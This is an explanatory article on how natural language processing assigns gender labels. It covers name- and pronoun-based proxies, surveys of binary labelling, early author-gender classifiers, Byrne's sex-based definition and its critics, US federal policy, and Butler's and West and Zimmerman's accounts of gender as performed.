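# Gender as a Social Construct in Natural Language Processing: The Performativity Argument and Gender Labels

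## How language technology assigns gender labels

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds programs to analyse, translate and write human language. Many of these programs treat gender as an *attribute*, a property of a text or its author, like age or formality, that a program predicts or takes as an instruction. The value that a dataset or system stores for this attribute, usually "male" or "female", is a *gender label*. Most NLP work has treated the label as a fixed fact about a person. But critics who draw on the philosopher Judith Butler regard gender as a social construct, a category shaped by social practices, and doubt that a fixed label can capture it.

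### From a review to a label

Suppose that a diner called Alex posts this on a restaurant site:

> Took my husband here for our anniversary. The gnocchi were gorgeous, the wait was not. Forty minutes for a table we had booked! – Alex

A *proxy* is the evidence from which someone infers a gender label, such as a first name. For example, a research team studying how men and women write about food downloads a hundred thousand reviews and needs a gender for every reviewer. It looks up each first name in a table of birth records. One reviewer, Alex, left the gender field blank in the user profile, but more boys than girls in the table have that name, so the team's dataset lists the review as "male".

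The team then trains a *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into categories. They run it on many labelled reviews and adjust its internal weights until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. For a new review, the trained classifier returns a probability for each category. It might return "female, 0.8" for Alex's review, because "my husband" appeared mostly under women's names in the training data. The team scores this as an error because it doesn't match the label from the name table. But Alex could be a woman, a man with a husband, or neither a man nor a woman, and the team hasn't asked. The classifier's accuracy is its rate of agreement with the proxy, so it reflects people's gender only as far as the proxy does.

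The label then passes to *downstream systems*, applications that use a model or dataset made earlier. A style-transfer program, which changes one attribute of a text while keeping its content, can take Alex's review with the instruction "female" and add wording associated with that label in its training data. A booking chatbot can read "male" from the stored record and greet Alex as "sir". If Alex is not a man, that greeting is *misgendering*. *ProText* (2026), a benchmark for measuring misgendering in long texts, defines it as referring to a person in gendered language that does not match their gender identity.

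Current chat models can assign gender labels without a name table or a purpose-built classifier. For *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), researchers wrote passages in the style of primary-school children, asked large language models for the writer's age and gender, and coded the replies as girl, boy or non-binary. No reply could be correct, because no child had written the passages. The paper therefore defines gender as the category that a model attributes to a hypothetical writer based on stereotyped cues.

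### What the label might refer to

Whether "male" is the right label for Alex depends on what the team wants the label to record. There are at least six candidates:

- *Sex* refers to bodily characteristics. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, give chromosomes, gene expression and genitalia as examples, and treat gender as social.
- *Gender identity* is a person's own sense of their gender.
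- *Gender expression* is the way a person shows gender to others, for instance through clothes, voice or choice of words.
- *Perceived gender* is what other people take someone to be. A reader who pictures a woman on reaching "my husband" has perceived one.
- *Grammatical gender* sorts nouns into classes with which other words must agree. French has two such classes and some Bantu languages have many more.
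- *The gender of pronouns* is the form, such as "he", "she" or "they", that a speaker uses for a particular person.

The pronoun used for a person may not indicate their gender. Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, give the example of men who perform drag and go by "she" on stage and "he" off it. A program that inferred gender from pronouns would label the same man "female" in a review of the show and "male" in an article about his day job.

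The field's vocabulary does little to separate the six candidates, so a dataset column headed "gender" may hold any of them. Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, recounts that "gender" was a term of grammar until feminist scholars began using it in the mid-1970s for the social organisation of relations between the sexes. *GKnow* (2026), a benchmark that separates gender bias from factual gender, notes that NLP researchers now use "male" and "female" alongside "man" and "woman" as values of gender, and it does the same. The study of children's writing avoids "male" and "female" because they more commonly denote sex. Cao and Daumé use them for gender and call the distinction contestable.

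The *folk view* of gender is common but inaccurate. It holds that there are two genders, that nobody changes from one to the other, and that the body determines which one a person has. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, observed that researchers in human-computer interaction too often treated gender this way. Cao and Daumé add a linguistic assumption, that gendered words always match the gender of the people they refer to. If all this were true, a name, a pronoun and a photograph would be interchangeable evidence of a person's gender, and mixing them would do no harm. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research*, list counterexamples to the folk view, including intersex people, trans people, nonbinary people and the many cultures that recognise more than two genders. They add that people do not in practice inspect bodies before deciding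 what gender someone is.

### What each proxy measures

Without the folk view, each proxy measures something of its own.

A gender label inferred from a first name reflects the recorded genders of people with that name, often in a birth register, and these vary by place. Stańczak and Augenstein note that "Andrea" is a man's name in Italian and a woman's in English, German and Spanish, and that many Chinese and Turkish first names are gender-neutral. A team can keep only the names it can assign with confidence, but Devinney and colleagues warn that this skews a study towards the cultural majority for whom records exist. They also found that every name-based method in their survey allowed for only two genders, so nonbinary people are always mislabelled. Names work better for studying groups than for labelling individuals. For example, researchers can use a set of names common among Black women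 of one generation in the United States to compare how a model treats that group and others, without classifying any individual.

Pronouns show how a writer refers to someone. Devinney and colleagues count them among the better proxies for gender in English, particularly when researchers include pronouns other than "he" and "she". They don't help with Alex, who writes in the first person, and they don't work at all in some languages. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025) report in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* that when researchers translated an English bias test into Finnish, "He was timid" and "She was timid" both became "Hän oli arka", which left nothing to compare. The researchers used gendered names instead, which are also an imperfect proxy but have different faults.

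Word lists and word pairs, such as "king" and "queen", deal with the gender of words. "Mother" is a feminine word whether or not it refers to a particular mother. Researchers use these lists mainly to test which other words a model associates with each gender, but the choice of entries can reintroduce the folk view of gender. According to Devinney and colleagues, one widely reused list of words "associated with gender by definition" includes "uterus", "testosterone" and "ovarian cancer". They also question pairs that supposedly differ only in gender, since "spinster" is an insult and "bachelor" is not.

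Grammatical gender is a way of classifying nouns. In Icelandic, the masculine noun *hjúkrunarfræðingur* is used for nurses of any gender, even though a feminine word exists, so the noun's gender doesn't reliably indicate the nurse's gender.

A profile field records the option a user picked on the day they filled it in. Cao and Daumé found that some researchers collected years of a person's posts and assumed the person's gender had not changed. A label based on a profile photo records how a human or facial-analysis software judged the appearance of whoever is in it. Many people do not post their own face (Alex's photo shows a dog), and commercial gender classifiers have been least accurate for dark-skinned women.

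When annotators guess a person's gender, they record perceived gender, and their expectations influence the guess. An experiment by Cao and Daumé on a related task shows how strong such expectations can be. They gave crowd workers Wikipedia passages containing a pronoun and two names, asked which name the pronoun referred to, and hid different kinds of gender cue in turn. Accuracy fell significantly when they replaced "he" and "she" with neutral forms, and names also mattered. Hiding words like "sister" or titles like "Mrs" made no significant difference, though titles appeared in only 3% of the passages. They concluded that the workers relied mostly on social stereotypes. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) examines the same concern in descriptions of people's appearance, which some guidelines recommend as a neutral alternative to identity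 labels.

Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, recommended self-report, or self-identification, as the standard wherever researchers can get it. Self-report records a person's choice among the options offered, and those options can be poor. Every speech dataset audited in *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026) contains labels that the speakers provided themselves, but three of the datasets offer only male and female. Another has four mutually exclusive choices, "male/masculine", "female/feminine", "non-binary" and "transgender", so a trans woman has to choose between "female/feminine" and "transgender" even though both are true.

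### The survey of 176 papers

Devinney and colleagues read 176 papers on detecting or reducing gender bias in NLP. They counted how often researchers rely on each proxy and examined what they assume about gender when they do. The papers cover only the researchers with the most reason to think about gender, so the rest of NLP has probably thought about it less.

The researchers collected the papers in two rounds. In June and July 2020 they took 126 from the bibliographies of two earlier publications, choosing papers in which gender was prominent, judging by title and abstract. In September 2021 they ran a keyword search for work published in 2020 and 2021 and found 90 more. They discarded five as duplicates or off topic and randomly selected 50 of the remaining 85. They then tagged each paper for its theory of gender and the proxies it used for gender, with more than one tag allowed.

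In the first round, 118 of the 126 papers (94%) considered only men and women, as did 41 of 50 (82%) in the second. Close to half the papers in each round (62 in the first and 24 in the second) were tagged "underspecified", meaning that the paper never clearly states what gender is and a reader has to infer it from the methods. All 62 in the first round used two categories. Another seven first-round papers gave too little information to infer any definition. These were not counted as binary, so 118 may be an undercount. Only one first-round paper, by Cao and Daumé, included trans people in both its theory and its method.

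*Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) misreports the binary share as "over 93%" of all 176 articles. That figure is for the first round only, and the share across both rounds is 159 of 176, or about 90%. The error also hides the fall in the share between rounds. The fall is probably real but hard to measure, because the two rounds used different selection methods and, in a sample of 50, a difference of five papers changes the share by ten points.

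The proxy counts, again with some papers appearing in several rows, were as follows.

| Proxy | First round (126 papers) | Second round (50 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 34 | 18 |
| Word lists | 31 | 15 |
| Word pairs | 26 | 9 |
| First names | 21 | 8 |
| Annotated gender labels of any kind | 12 | 6 |
| Grammatical gender | 6 | 4 |
| Author's gender (annotators' inference in the first round, self-identification in the second) | 5 | 1 |
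| Profile photo labelled by people | 3 | 1 |
| Profile photo labelled by software | 3 | 0 |
| Pairs of whole sentences | 2 | 0 |
| Unspecified or not applicable | 11 | 2 |

Word-based proxies dominate because most of this research studies people mentioned in texts or the associations inside a model. Fewer papers study authors like Alex. Only one paper in the author row uses authors' self-identification, though the row for annotated labels may include a few more.

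The survey describes the field up to 2021. More recently, *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias from four leading groups of venues, covering ten years and gathered in January 2025. Of these, 151 dealt with gender, and 138 of those (91%) used only two genders. The ten-year window overlaps with the earlier survey, so the similar percentage does not prove that nothing changed after 2021, but it does rule out any large move away from binary labels across the decade as a whole.

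Researchers do seem to admit the problem more often now. Ghosh and Wilson found that 114 of the 138 papers that treat gender as binary name this as a limitation. In the earlier review by Devinney and colleagues, about a fifth of the papers in the first round and a third in the second acknowledged that gender is not binary but did not use methods that reflected this. The papers in the newer review usually blame existing datasets for having only two labels. Each new study then tests its methods on the same two categories, and its results give the next team another reason to keep them.

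Work on languages other than English is somewhat less uniform. Gamboa and colleagues examined 106 papers on bias in multilingual and non-English models, published by the end of 2024, of which 92 studied gender. In 72 papers the proxies represented only men and women. Eighteen included nonbinary identities and eight included transgender identities. All these counts depend partly on the coders' judgement. In *Queer NLP*, Weber, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that research on "gender-fair language" covers both gender-neutral and gender-inclusive wording, and that it is often unclear whether a paper assumes two genders or more.

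### Three positions

Researchers who treat gender as a fixed variable, as the early gender-prediction studies did, hold that Alex has a stable gender which writing partly reveals, so a label is either right or wrong. Those who follow Butler hold that repeated acts guided by social norms produce gender, so a fixed label misdescribes what Alex is doing in the review and may strengthen those norms. Others would keep gender labels as long as researchers state what each label measures and how they assigned it. Larson, who is among them, proposed four guidelines for this purpose.

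## The case for treating gender as a fixed variable

Researchers can defend recording one gender per person, and expecting it not to change, in three ways. The predictive argument is that if a program can recover the label from text far more often than guessing would, the label tracks something real, and an engineer can use it without a theory of gender. The practical argument is that fixed labels meet research needs such as comparable results and enough people in each group. The sex-based argument is that "man" and "woman", or at least the categories worth recording, refer to bodies. Early gender-prediction studies rarely spell out these arguments, and Larson found that hardly any of those he reviewed defined gender.

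### Predicting gender from text

*Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender* (Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni, 2002) tested whether formal writing differs between men and women; some researchers had expected that it would not. The study used 566 books and articles from the British National Corpus, with equal numbers by women and men in each genre. Its program ignored most words that reveal a topic and counted 1,081 features, consisting of function words, such as "the", "with" and "not", and short sequences of parts of speech. To classify a document, the program multiplied each feature's frequency by a weight learned in training, added the results and output "female" if the total passed a threshold. With only sixteen features, it correctly classified about 77% of fiction and 79% of non-fiction. The gender labels came with the corpus, and Larson points out that the researchers did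 not explain how the labels had been assigned.

For *Mining the Blogosphere* (2007), Argamon, Koppel and colleagues used labels that bloggers had given themselves. In August 2004 they downloaded every sufficiently long blog on one site whose author had filled in an age and a gender. They dropped some ages to keep the age groups distinct, then deleted surplus blogs so that each group had equal numbers of male and female authors. This left 19,320 blogs. The data became *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, in which each file name contains the blogger's gender and age and, where known, industry and star sign.

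Twitter profiles had no gender field, so in 2010 Rao and colleagues looked for accounts connected with sororities and fraternities (American student societies for women and men) and with "male and female hygiene products", a phrase Larson quotes from their paper. This gave them about 500 users of each gender.

The method is circular. A student whose account advertises her sorority has presented herself as a woman in a very conventional way, and she may well write more conventionally than other women. A classifier trained and tested on such accounts learns which conspicuous displays of gender go together. Its accuracy is poor evidence of how well it would classify a woman who tweets only about chess, because the search would not have found her account. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2014), in *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, objected that Rao and colleagues had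 built assumptions about gender into their data collection.

A year after Rao's study, Burger, Henderson and colleagues, in *Discriminating Gender on Twitter* (2011), found a less circular source of gender labels. Many Twitter users linked to a personal blog, and several blog sites asked for gender in a drop-down menu. The researchers followed the links and obtained labels for about 184,000 users. They also read the Twitter self-descriptions of 1,000 users, looking for phrases like "mother to 3 boys". Of the 150 users with such a phrase, 136 had also picked a gender on their blog, and it matched the phrase every time. The researchers acknowledged that this could just mean that people who misstate their gender do so consistently, but they thought few would go to the trouble.

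The table shows each study's best result from text alone, across all its genres or users, next to the score from always guessing the most common label. The figure for Rao and colleagues is the one Burger and colleagues report.

| Study | Texts | Classifier | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koppel and colleagues | 566 books and articles | 77.3% | 50% |
| Argamon and colleagues | 19,320 blogs | 80.5% | 50% |
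| Rao and colleagues | Tweets by about 1,000 users | 72.3% | about 50% |
| Burger and colleagues | Tweets by about 184,000 users | 75.5% | 54.9% |

Burger and colleagues also paid crowd workers to read the same tweets and guess each user's gender. A majority vote of five workers was right 65.7% of the time, and fewer than 5% of the workers who judged at least 100 users beat the program. In *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?*, Cesare, Grant and colleagues (2017) later reviewed 71 studies that predicted gender. The 53 that reported accuracy averaged 83%.

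Chance cannot explain results like these. Men also used more articles and women more pronouns in all three kinds of writing: novels, non-fiction and blogs. An advertiser who wants to show a product mostly to women could benefit from a classifier that is right three times in four, without having to define "woman".

But it is less clear what the classifiers detect. When Koppel and colleagues trained their program on fiction and tested it on non-fiction, or the reverse, it did barely better than chance. Their word counts may explain why. Men's fiction averaged 732 pronouns per 10,000 words, and women's non-fiction only 331. A program that has learned from fiction to associate few pronouns with men will tend to label every non-fiction author "male", which is correct for half of a balanced sample. Some of the clues may also depend on subject matter. "She" was twice as common in women's fiction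 as in men's, which could be because women wrote more about female characters.

The blog study by Argamon and colleagues has a similar complication. Among 316 words that were informative about both age and gender, every word that women used more than men, except "husband", was also one that teenagers used more than bloggers over 30. Argamon and colleagues proposed that a single contrast, between writing about one's inner life and writing about the outside world, explains both patterns. They allowed that men and women might just prefer different genres of blog, but thought a more general cause was more likely because the same differences appear in published books. In either case, the program detects a way of writing that is more common among women but that a teenage boy who keeps a diary may also use.

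A proxy can predict a gender label very well without showing what the label means. The highest scores come from evidence other than prose. In the study by Burger and colleagues, a user's full name alone gave 89.1% accuracy, and adding the tweets and the rest of the profile raised it only to 92%. Names predict gender labels because parents usually choose them to match a baby's sex. Cesare and colleagues cite a study that reached 71.4% from only the colours of Twitter profiles, though nobody thinks that preferring certain colours makes someone a woman.

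The predictive argument shows that gender labels are not arbitrary, but it does not show that gender is fixed. Each of these datasets stores one gender per author, so even a perfect classifier could not have revealed a change in an author's gender.

### Comparing groups

The practical argument is that studies need categories that stay the same across datasets and have enough people in them. This argument does not depend on whether text reveals gender.

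Suppose a health agency estimates support for a vaccine from tweets. Cesare and colleagues cite a finding that about 72% of the Twitter users who gave a first name were male. If 40% of men and 60% of women support the vaccine, a sample with that imbalance will show 0.72 × 40% + 0.28 × 60%, or about 46% support. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, the true figure is 50%. If the agency has a gender label for each user, it can correct the error by giving women's tweets more weight. The agency could also use these labels to check whether a new health programme was reaching women less often than men. Larson accepts that researchers need gender as a category when they check a system for gender bias.

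Estimates for small groups are imprecise. The margin of error for a percentage is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the measured proportion and *n* is the number of people in the group. If a chatbot misunderstands 20% of requests from 500 women, the margin is about 3.5 percentage points. For ten nonbinary users at the same error rate, it is about 25 points (and the formula itself is unreliable for so few people), so the team could hardly tell a fair system from a very unfair one. Open-ended categories make this worse. Facebook began offering a free-text gender option in 2015, and Larson notes that using every label people enter makes classification difficult and the results hard to explain. In one of his own studies, participants given an open text box entered eight different labels, which he sorted into two groups.

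Scores on graded measures of gender are hard to compare across decades. The Bem Sex Role Inventory, a questionnaire from 1974, scores people on traits then considered masculine, such as self-reliance, and feminine, such as sympathy. Larson cites an analysis of studies that used it, in which women's masculinity scores rose steadily over 15 years. A researcher comparing women's scores from different decades would be measuring changes in the stereotypes along with changes in women. The labels "male" and "female" don't change in this way, although people's expectations of each group do.

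These are good reasons to have a category for women and a category for men, but comparisons between them depend on accurate labels. If the health agency has equal numbers of men and women, and its classifier mislabels a fifth of each, the group labelled "female" is 80% women and 20% men. Measured support is then 56% in that group and 44% in the group labelled "male", a gap of 12 points when the true gap is 20. In general, if a share *e* of each of two equal groups has the wrong label, and the errors are unrelated to people's answers, the measured gap is (1 − 2*e*) times the true one. A team that audits its chatbot with labels from an 80% accurate classifier would therefore underestimate how unequally the chatbot treats men and women.

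Using the same two words in every dataset doesn't guarantee that the datasets are comparable either. An unknown cataloguer assigned the label "female" in the corpus of books, while bloggers chose it themselves in the blog data. Rao and colleagues often based it on something like membership of a sorority.

The argument also doesn't justify putting everyone into two categories. A sample of ten nonbinary people is too small for most comparisons, but counting them as men or women adds errors to those two groups without producing any information about the ten. The practical argument supports using a stable label for most people during a study, which is compatible with almost any theory of what gender is.

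### Defining women and men by sex

The third argument is about what makes a label correct. If a woman is an adult human female, then a fact about Alex's body makes Alex's label right or wrong, and names, pronouns and prose style are at best evidence of that fact.

Byrne (2020), in *Are women adult human females?*, argues in detail that someone is a woman if and only if they are an adult human female. He means this definition to hold in every possible situation, including imaginary societies very unlike ours, though he allows that it may be only a very good approximation. He therefore treats *woman* as a biological category, while most philosophers who have considered the question regard it as a social one, like *wife* or *firefighter*.

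He offers six considerations in its favour. The one he finds most compelling is that English has words for the adult females of many species, such as "doe", "mare" and "hen". He thinks it would be astounding if it had none for our own, and "woman" is the only candidate. He also notes that dictionaries define "woman" as an adult human female. He admits that dictionaries can mislead, but defining a social category in purely biological terms would be a strange mistake for a lexicographer to make.

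Two of his arguments concern what people can know. Mitochondrial Eve, the most recent woman from whom all living people descend through mothers alone, lived over 100,000 years ago. No one knows her social role or how she saw herself, yet a newspaper can correctly call her a woman. Likewise, people who see that a newborn is female know that she is a girl before they know anything about her upbringing or psychology. If *girl* is a biological category, then *woman* presumably is too.

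Byrne also considers people who swap roles. The writer Norah Vincent lived for a time disguised as a man called Ned and joined a men's bowling team, but she remained a woman throughout, as Byrne's definition implies. Finally, he observes that people often use "woman" or "girl" interchangeably with "female". For example, the trans writer Julia Serano describes childhood dreams of being a girl and a desire to be female without distinguishing the two.

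Byrne also answers objections based on intersex people and trans people. He answers the first by inventing a condition in which a person looks and develops like a female but has no sex chromosomes or ovaries. He says such people should be treated as women, but it doesn't follow that they are women, just as some children should be treated as adults though they aren't adults. If they are women because of their biology, a slightly more complicated biological definition will cover them. The objection from trans people is potentially more serious, because the definition fails if trans women are women and are not female. Byrne replies that philosophers who argue this way usually assume that trans women are women, which is part of what is in dispute.

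Robin Dembroff's *Escaping the Natural Attitude About Gender* (2020), an early response, criticises Byrne's assumptions and method and notes that anti-trans activists use "women are adult human females" as a slogan. Byrne replied in *Gender Muddle* (2021). Whether a sentence is true doesn't depend on who uses it, so the more important challenge is to Byrne's evidence. Heartsilver's *Deflating Byrne's "Are Women Adult Human Females?"* (2021) makes that challenge most fully, going through all six of Byrne's considerations.

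Heartsilver (a pseudonym) starts with the word "adult". Womanhood does not begin when puberty ends, since an 11-year-old who has finished puberty is not yet a woman and a 25-year-old who has not is no longer a girl. People in the United States start calling someone a woman at around 18 or 21 because of laws and customs about independence, marriage and responsibility. *Woman* is therefore at least partly a social category, even if every woman is female.

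"Female" is also less precise than Byrne needs, since he takes it to refer to reproductive biology. Heartsilver replies that people use the word in other ways, and that one of the senses in Webster's dictionary concerns gender identity. When Serano wished as a child to be female, for example, she probably wasn't wishing for ovaries. So a dictionary definition of a woman as an adult human female does not settle whether trans women are women.

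Much of the remaining evidence fits rival theories equally well. If being a woman depends on a person's own sense of gender, Norah Vincent also remained a woman, because her sense of gender had not changed. Eve's case counts as evidence only if she was not what we would now call a trans man. Words for people often differ from words for animals. An adoptive mother, for example, is a mother although she has no biological tie to the child.

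Heartsilver's reply is strong against the claim that Byrne's evidence settles the matter, but it doesn't refute his definition and isn't meant to. Heartsilver also offers no positive argument that trans women are women. In a further response, *The Female of the Species*, Byrne (2022) called the critique a "probing and comprehensive stress-test".

The dispute over "female" matters a great deal for a dataset because it determines whether a trans woman who picks "female" from a menu has given a correct answer. The dispute over "adult" hardly matters, since gender labels apply to 13-year-old bloggers as well as to adults.

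A more modest version of the argument avoids the philosophy of language. Whatever "woman" means, sex may be what matters for some purposes. A program that searches hospital notes for patients due for cervical screening needs information about bodies, and gender identity is no substitute. Even here a sex label is only a proxy, since some women have had a hysterectomy. For most text, information about sex isn't available. A team with only Alex's restaurant review would have to infer Alex's sex from the same evidence it used to infer gender, which was the name and the words "my husband".

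### Sex in US federal policy

President Trump's executive order of January 20, 2025, *Defending Women from Gender Ideology Extremism and Restoring Biological Truth to the Federal Government*, defines sex for the US government's own use as an "immutable biological classification as either male or female". It defines women and girls as adult and juvenile human females, as Byrne does, and a female as a person belonging, at conception, to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell. Under the order, federal forms that ask for a person's sex must list male or female and must not ask for gender identity. In November 2025 the Supreme Court let the State Department apply a passport policy based on the order while a lawsuit against the policy continued.

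A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, followed on July 23, 2025. It limits federal purchases of large language models to those that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order lists "transgenderism" among the concepts it objects to incorporating into AI, and it cites a model's answer that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. It does not define sex or require developers to label anyone. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out such orders, issued guidance on the two principles in December 2025.

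These rules apply to federal agencies and, through contracts, to their suppliers. A research team that labels restaurant reviews without federal money or contracts can choose its own categories. The January order determines what federal forms record, but it is not evidence for Byrne's thesis, because a government can define a term for its own purposes regardless of what the word means elsewhere.

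### Why one rebuttal is not enough

A critic who refutes one of the three arguments still has to answer the other two. If everyone edited their posts with a chatbot, gender classifiers might do no better than guessing. Health agencies would still want to compare women with men using survey answers, and Byrne's definition would be unaffected because it doesn't depend on how women write. If Norah Vincent had kept a blog as Ned and every classifier had labelled it "male", she would still have been a woman on Byrne's view.

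Showing that *woman* is a social category would be equally inconclusive. *Firefighter* is a social category too, yet a program could probably recognise many firefighters from their posts, and a researcher could count them and compare their pay with that of police officers. The other two arguments would be no weaker if samples became large enough for a study to use twenty gender categories.

The arguments can even conflict. Two of the four early studies took their labels from what users had selected in their profiles. If a trans woman selected "female" and the classifier output "female", Argamon and colleagues would have counted the prediction as correct. On Byrne's definition, with "female" in its reproductive sense, both the label and the prediction would be wrong.

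## The argument that gender is performative

Byrne and the researchers who built gender classifiers both assume that a person's gender is settled before they write anything, and that writing can at most reveal it. Butler, who uses the pronoun "they", denies this. *Performativity* is Butler's thesis that repeated acts guided by norms produce gender rather than express one that already existed. A *norm* is a shared expectation about how people of a given category should behave, which others enforce through approval or sanction. "Performative" was originally a technical term for certain sentences. The argument is easiest to follow from that use, although Butler did not develop it in that order.

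### Sentences that do things

The English philosopher J. L. Austin introduced the term "performative" in lectures published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*. If a guest says "They got married in June", the sentence describes an event and is true or false. If a bride says "I do" during the ceremony, she is getting married, not describing something. Honig's *Performativity* explains this as Austin's contrast between *constative* utterances, which describe things, and *performative* utterances, which do things. Bets, promises and apologies are also performative.

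A performative can fail, though it can't be false. A stranger who breaks a bottle on a new ship and says "I name this ship the *Margaret*" has not named it, because naming a ship requires an accepted procedure and someone with the authority to carry it out. Austin also set aside words that actors speak on stage. Two actors who say "I do" in a play don't marry each other by saying it, and Austin called such uses "hollow or void" and parasitic on ordinary speech.

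The French philosopher Jacques Derrida objected to this treatment of the stage in his 1972 essay "Signature Event Context". Lloyd (2015) explains in *Performativity and Performance* that Derrida thought an actor's "I do" and a real bride's work in the same way, since both repeat a known formula. If the bride made up a sentence that nobody recognised as a vow, she wouldn't be married. Derrida called this repeatability *iterability*. A successful performative is always a kind of quotation, or *citation*, even when the speaker is sincere.

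Iterability also allows meanings to change, because anyone can repeat a formula in a new setting, and its earlier uses don't fix what it will mean there. For example, a couple who cannot legally marry can exchange vows outside a registry office as a protest. Their vows have force because the same words were used at earlier weddings, and the couple use that force to challenge the rule about who may marry.

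### From sentences to gender

Butler's first version of the thesis drew more on theatre than on Austin. *Performative Acts and Gender Constitution* (Butler, 1988) begins with Simone de Beauvoir's remark that one is not born a woman but becomes one, and describes gender as "an identity instituted through a stylized repetition of acts". The acts are mostly small and bodily, such as ways of walking, sitting, dressing and talking. Butler compares them to a script, which outlasts the actors who use it but needs actors to perform it, and which each actor interprets within limits. People also punish those who depart from the gender script.

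*Gender Trouble* (1990) contains the best-known statement of the thesis. Butler argues that behavior creates the impression of a feminine nature rather than expressing one. For example, a girl may learn to sit with her legs crossed, and to dress and speak in approved ways, because adults correct her whenever she slips. After years of this, she seems to have a feminine nature, both to others and to herself. Butler illustrates the argument with drag queens, who imitate femininity. On Butler's account, other women imitate it too, and there is no original femininity for any of them to copy.

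Derrida's ideas became central to the theory in 1993, with Butler's *Bodies That Matter*. Butler argued that a doctor who says "It's a girl" appears to describe the child but also cites a norm, and begins a long series of acts in which people treat the child as a girl and she learns to respond as one. Kakoliris relates this to *interpellation*, the philosopher Louis Althusser's term for the way people become a certain kind of subject when others address them as one. On this view, femininity is the effect of citing norms repeatedly, mostly under pressure. But no repetition is guaranteed to match the last, so norms can change.

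Adding the idea of citation fixed a weakness in the theory. According to *Power Trouble*, *Gender Trouble* was caught between determinism, the view that norms control people completely, and voluntarism, the view that people choose their genders. It did not explain how individuals and norms are connected. Citation connects them because a norm persists only while people keep citing it, and people need norms to do anything that others will recognise as masculine or feminine.

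### How performativity differs from performance and social construction

Some readers of *Gender Trouble* took it to mean that people can choose their gender. In *Bodies That Matter*, Butler rejected this picture of someone taking a gender from the closet in the morning and putting it back at night. *Theory That Matters* quotes Butler's warning that reducing performativity to performance "would be a mistake". An actor exists before the role and can stop playing it, but Butler claims that people become gendered through the acts themselves, so there is no earlier gendered self to choose the role.

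Butler also pointed out that everyday gender differs from a theatrical performance because the setting does not let onlookers dismiss it as just an act. An audience may applaud a cross-dressing performer in a theatre, yet the same person in the next seat on a bus can provoke fear, rage or even violence.

The claim that gender is performative is also stronger than the claim that it is a social construct. In *The Professor of Parody* (The New Republic, 1999), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum traces the weaker claim back at least to John Stuart Mill, who in 1869 called the supposed nature of women "an eminently artificial thing".

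Someone can accept Mill's view and still think that every adult has a fixed gender. The sociologists West and Zimmerman (1987) recall in *Doing Gender* that the theories of socialisation they taught in the late 1960s and early 1970s implied that society gave children their gender, but that by about the age of five it was as unchanging as sex. A researcher who believed those theories could reasonably store one gender label per adult. A critic who objects to the label must also argue that people go on producing gender throughout their lives.

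### Doing gender in everyday interaction

West and Zimmerman made that addition without drawing on Butler's philosophy. They separated three things that people conflate in everyday talk. *Sex* is a classification by agreed biological criteria. *Sex category* is the classification people display and others accept in daily life. *Gender* is the activity of managing one's behaviour in light of what others think appropriate for one's sex category.

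West and Zimmerman's main example is Agnes, a trans woman studied by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. Agnes grew up as a boy and began living as a woman at 17, some years before she had surgery. Until then she did not meet the usual biological criteria for being female, but people accepted her as a woman because of her figure, clothes and manner. She had to learn deliberately what other women had picked up as children. West and Zimmerman thought her case made visible the work that all women do, usually without noticing, and did not regard her as faking what real women do naturally.

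People categorised Agnes by what West and Zimmerman, following the sociologist Harvey Sacks, call an "if-can" test. If observers *can* see someone as a member of a category, they do so unless something conflicts with it, and they don't check a list of criteria first. West and Zimmerman cite a child who looked at a picture of a person in a suit and tie and said it was a man because he had a penis, although the child could see only the clothes. A reader who infers from "my husband" that Alex is a woman is applying the same test.

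Lloyd explains that West and Zimmerman hold that others can assess anyone's behaviour at any time against what they expect of a woman or a man. If colleagues call a female manager abrasive for writing a blunt email, they hold her responsible for not meeting their expectation of women and do not question the expectation. When people behave as expected, the expectation looks natural.

West and Zimmerman therefore deny that gender is a set of traits, a variable or a role. A nurse can leave that role at the end of a shift, but people don't stop being women or men in this way. West and Zimmerman also criticise survey researchers who infer respondents' gender from their voices on the telephone. These researchers assign a gender if the voice can be heard as a woman's or a man's (the "if-can" test), then record it as a trait of the respondent.

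The two theories differ over the self. West and Zimmerman describe people who manage their behaviour in front of others, and they don't need to deny that those people existed before the behaviour. Butler thinks the acts produce the gendered self. A critic of gender labels who wants to avoid that dispute can make much of their case using West and Zimmerman alone.

### How words come to suggest gender

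Neither theory explains how a particular word or sound comes to seem feminine. The linguistic anthropologist Elinor Ochs offered an answer in "Indexing Gender" (1992). To *index* something is to point to it, as smoke points to fire. Ochs argued that few features of language index gender directly. Most index a role, an activity or a *stance*, which is the speaker's attitude to the listener or the topic. They suggest gender only because people associate those roles, activities or stances with women or men.

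Her examples include two particles that Japanese speakers put at the end of sentences. *Wa* gives a sentence a gentle intensity and *ze* a coarse one. Because people expect women to be gentle and men to be coarse, *wa* sounds feminine and *ze* masculine. A man who wants to sound gentle can still use *wa* without claiming to be a woman.

The sociolinguist Penelope Eckert went further in "Variation and the Indexical Field" (2008), arguing that a feature of speech has a range of related possible meanings and that the setting helps determine which one listeners hear. In American English, a crisply pronounced "t" at the end of "right" can sound educated, careful, annoyed or prissy. One study she discussed followed a gay man training as a doctor. He used the crisp "t" more often in the clinic, where it helped him sound competent. At a barbecue with friends he used it less often but with longer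 bursts of air, as part of a playful "diva" persona. A program that treated a crisp "t" as a sign of one fixed identity would miss this difference in meaning.

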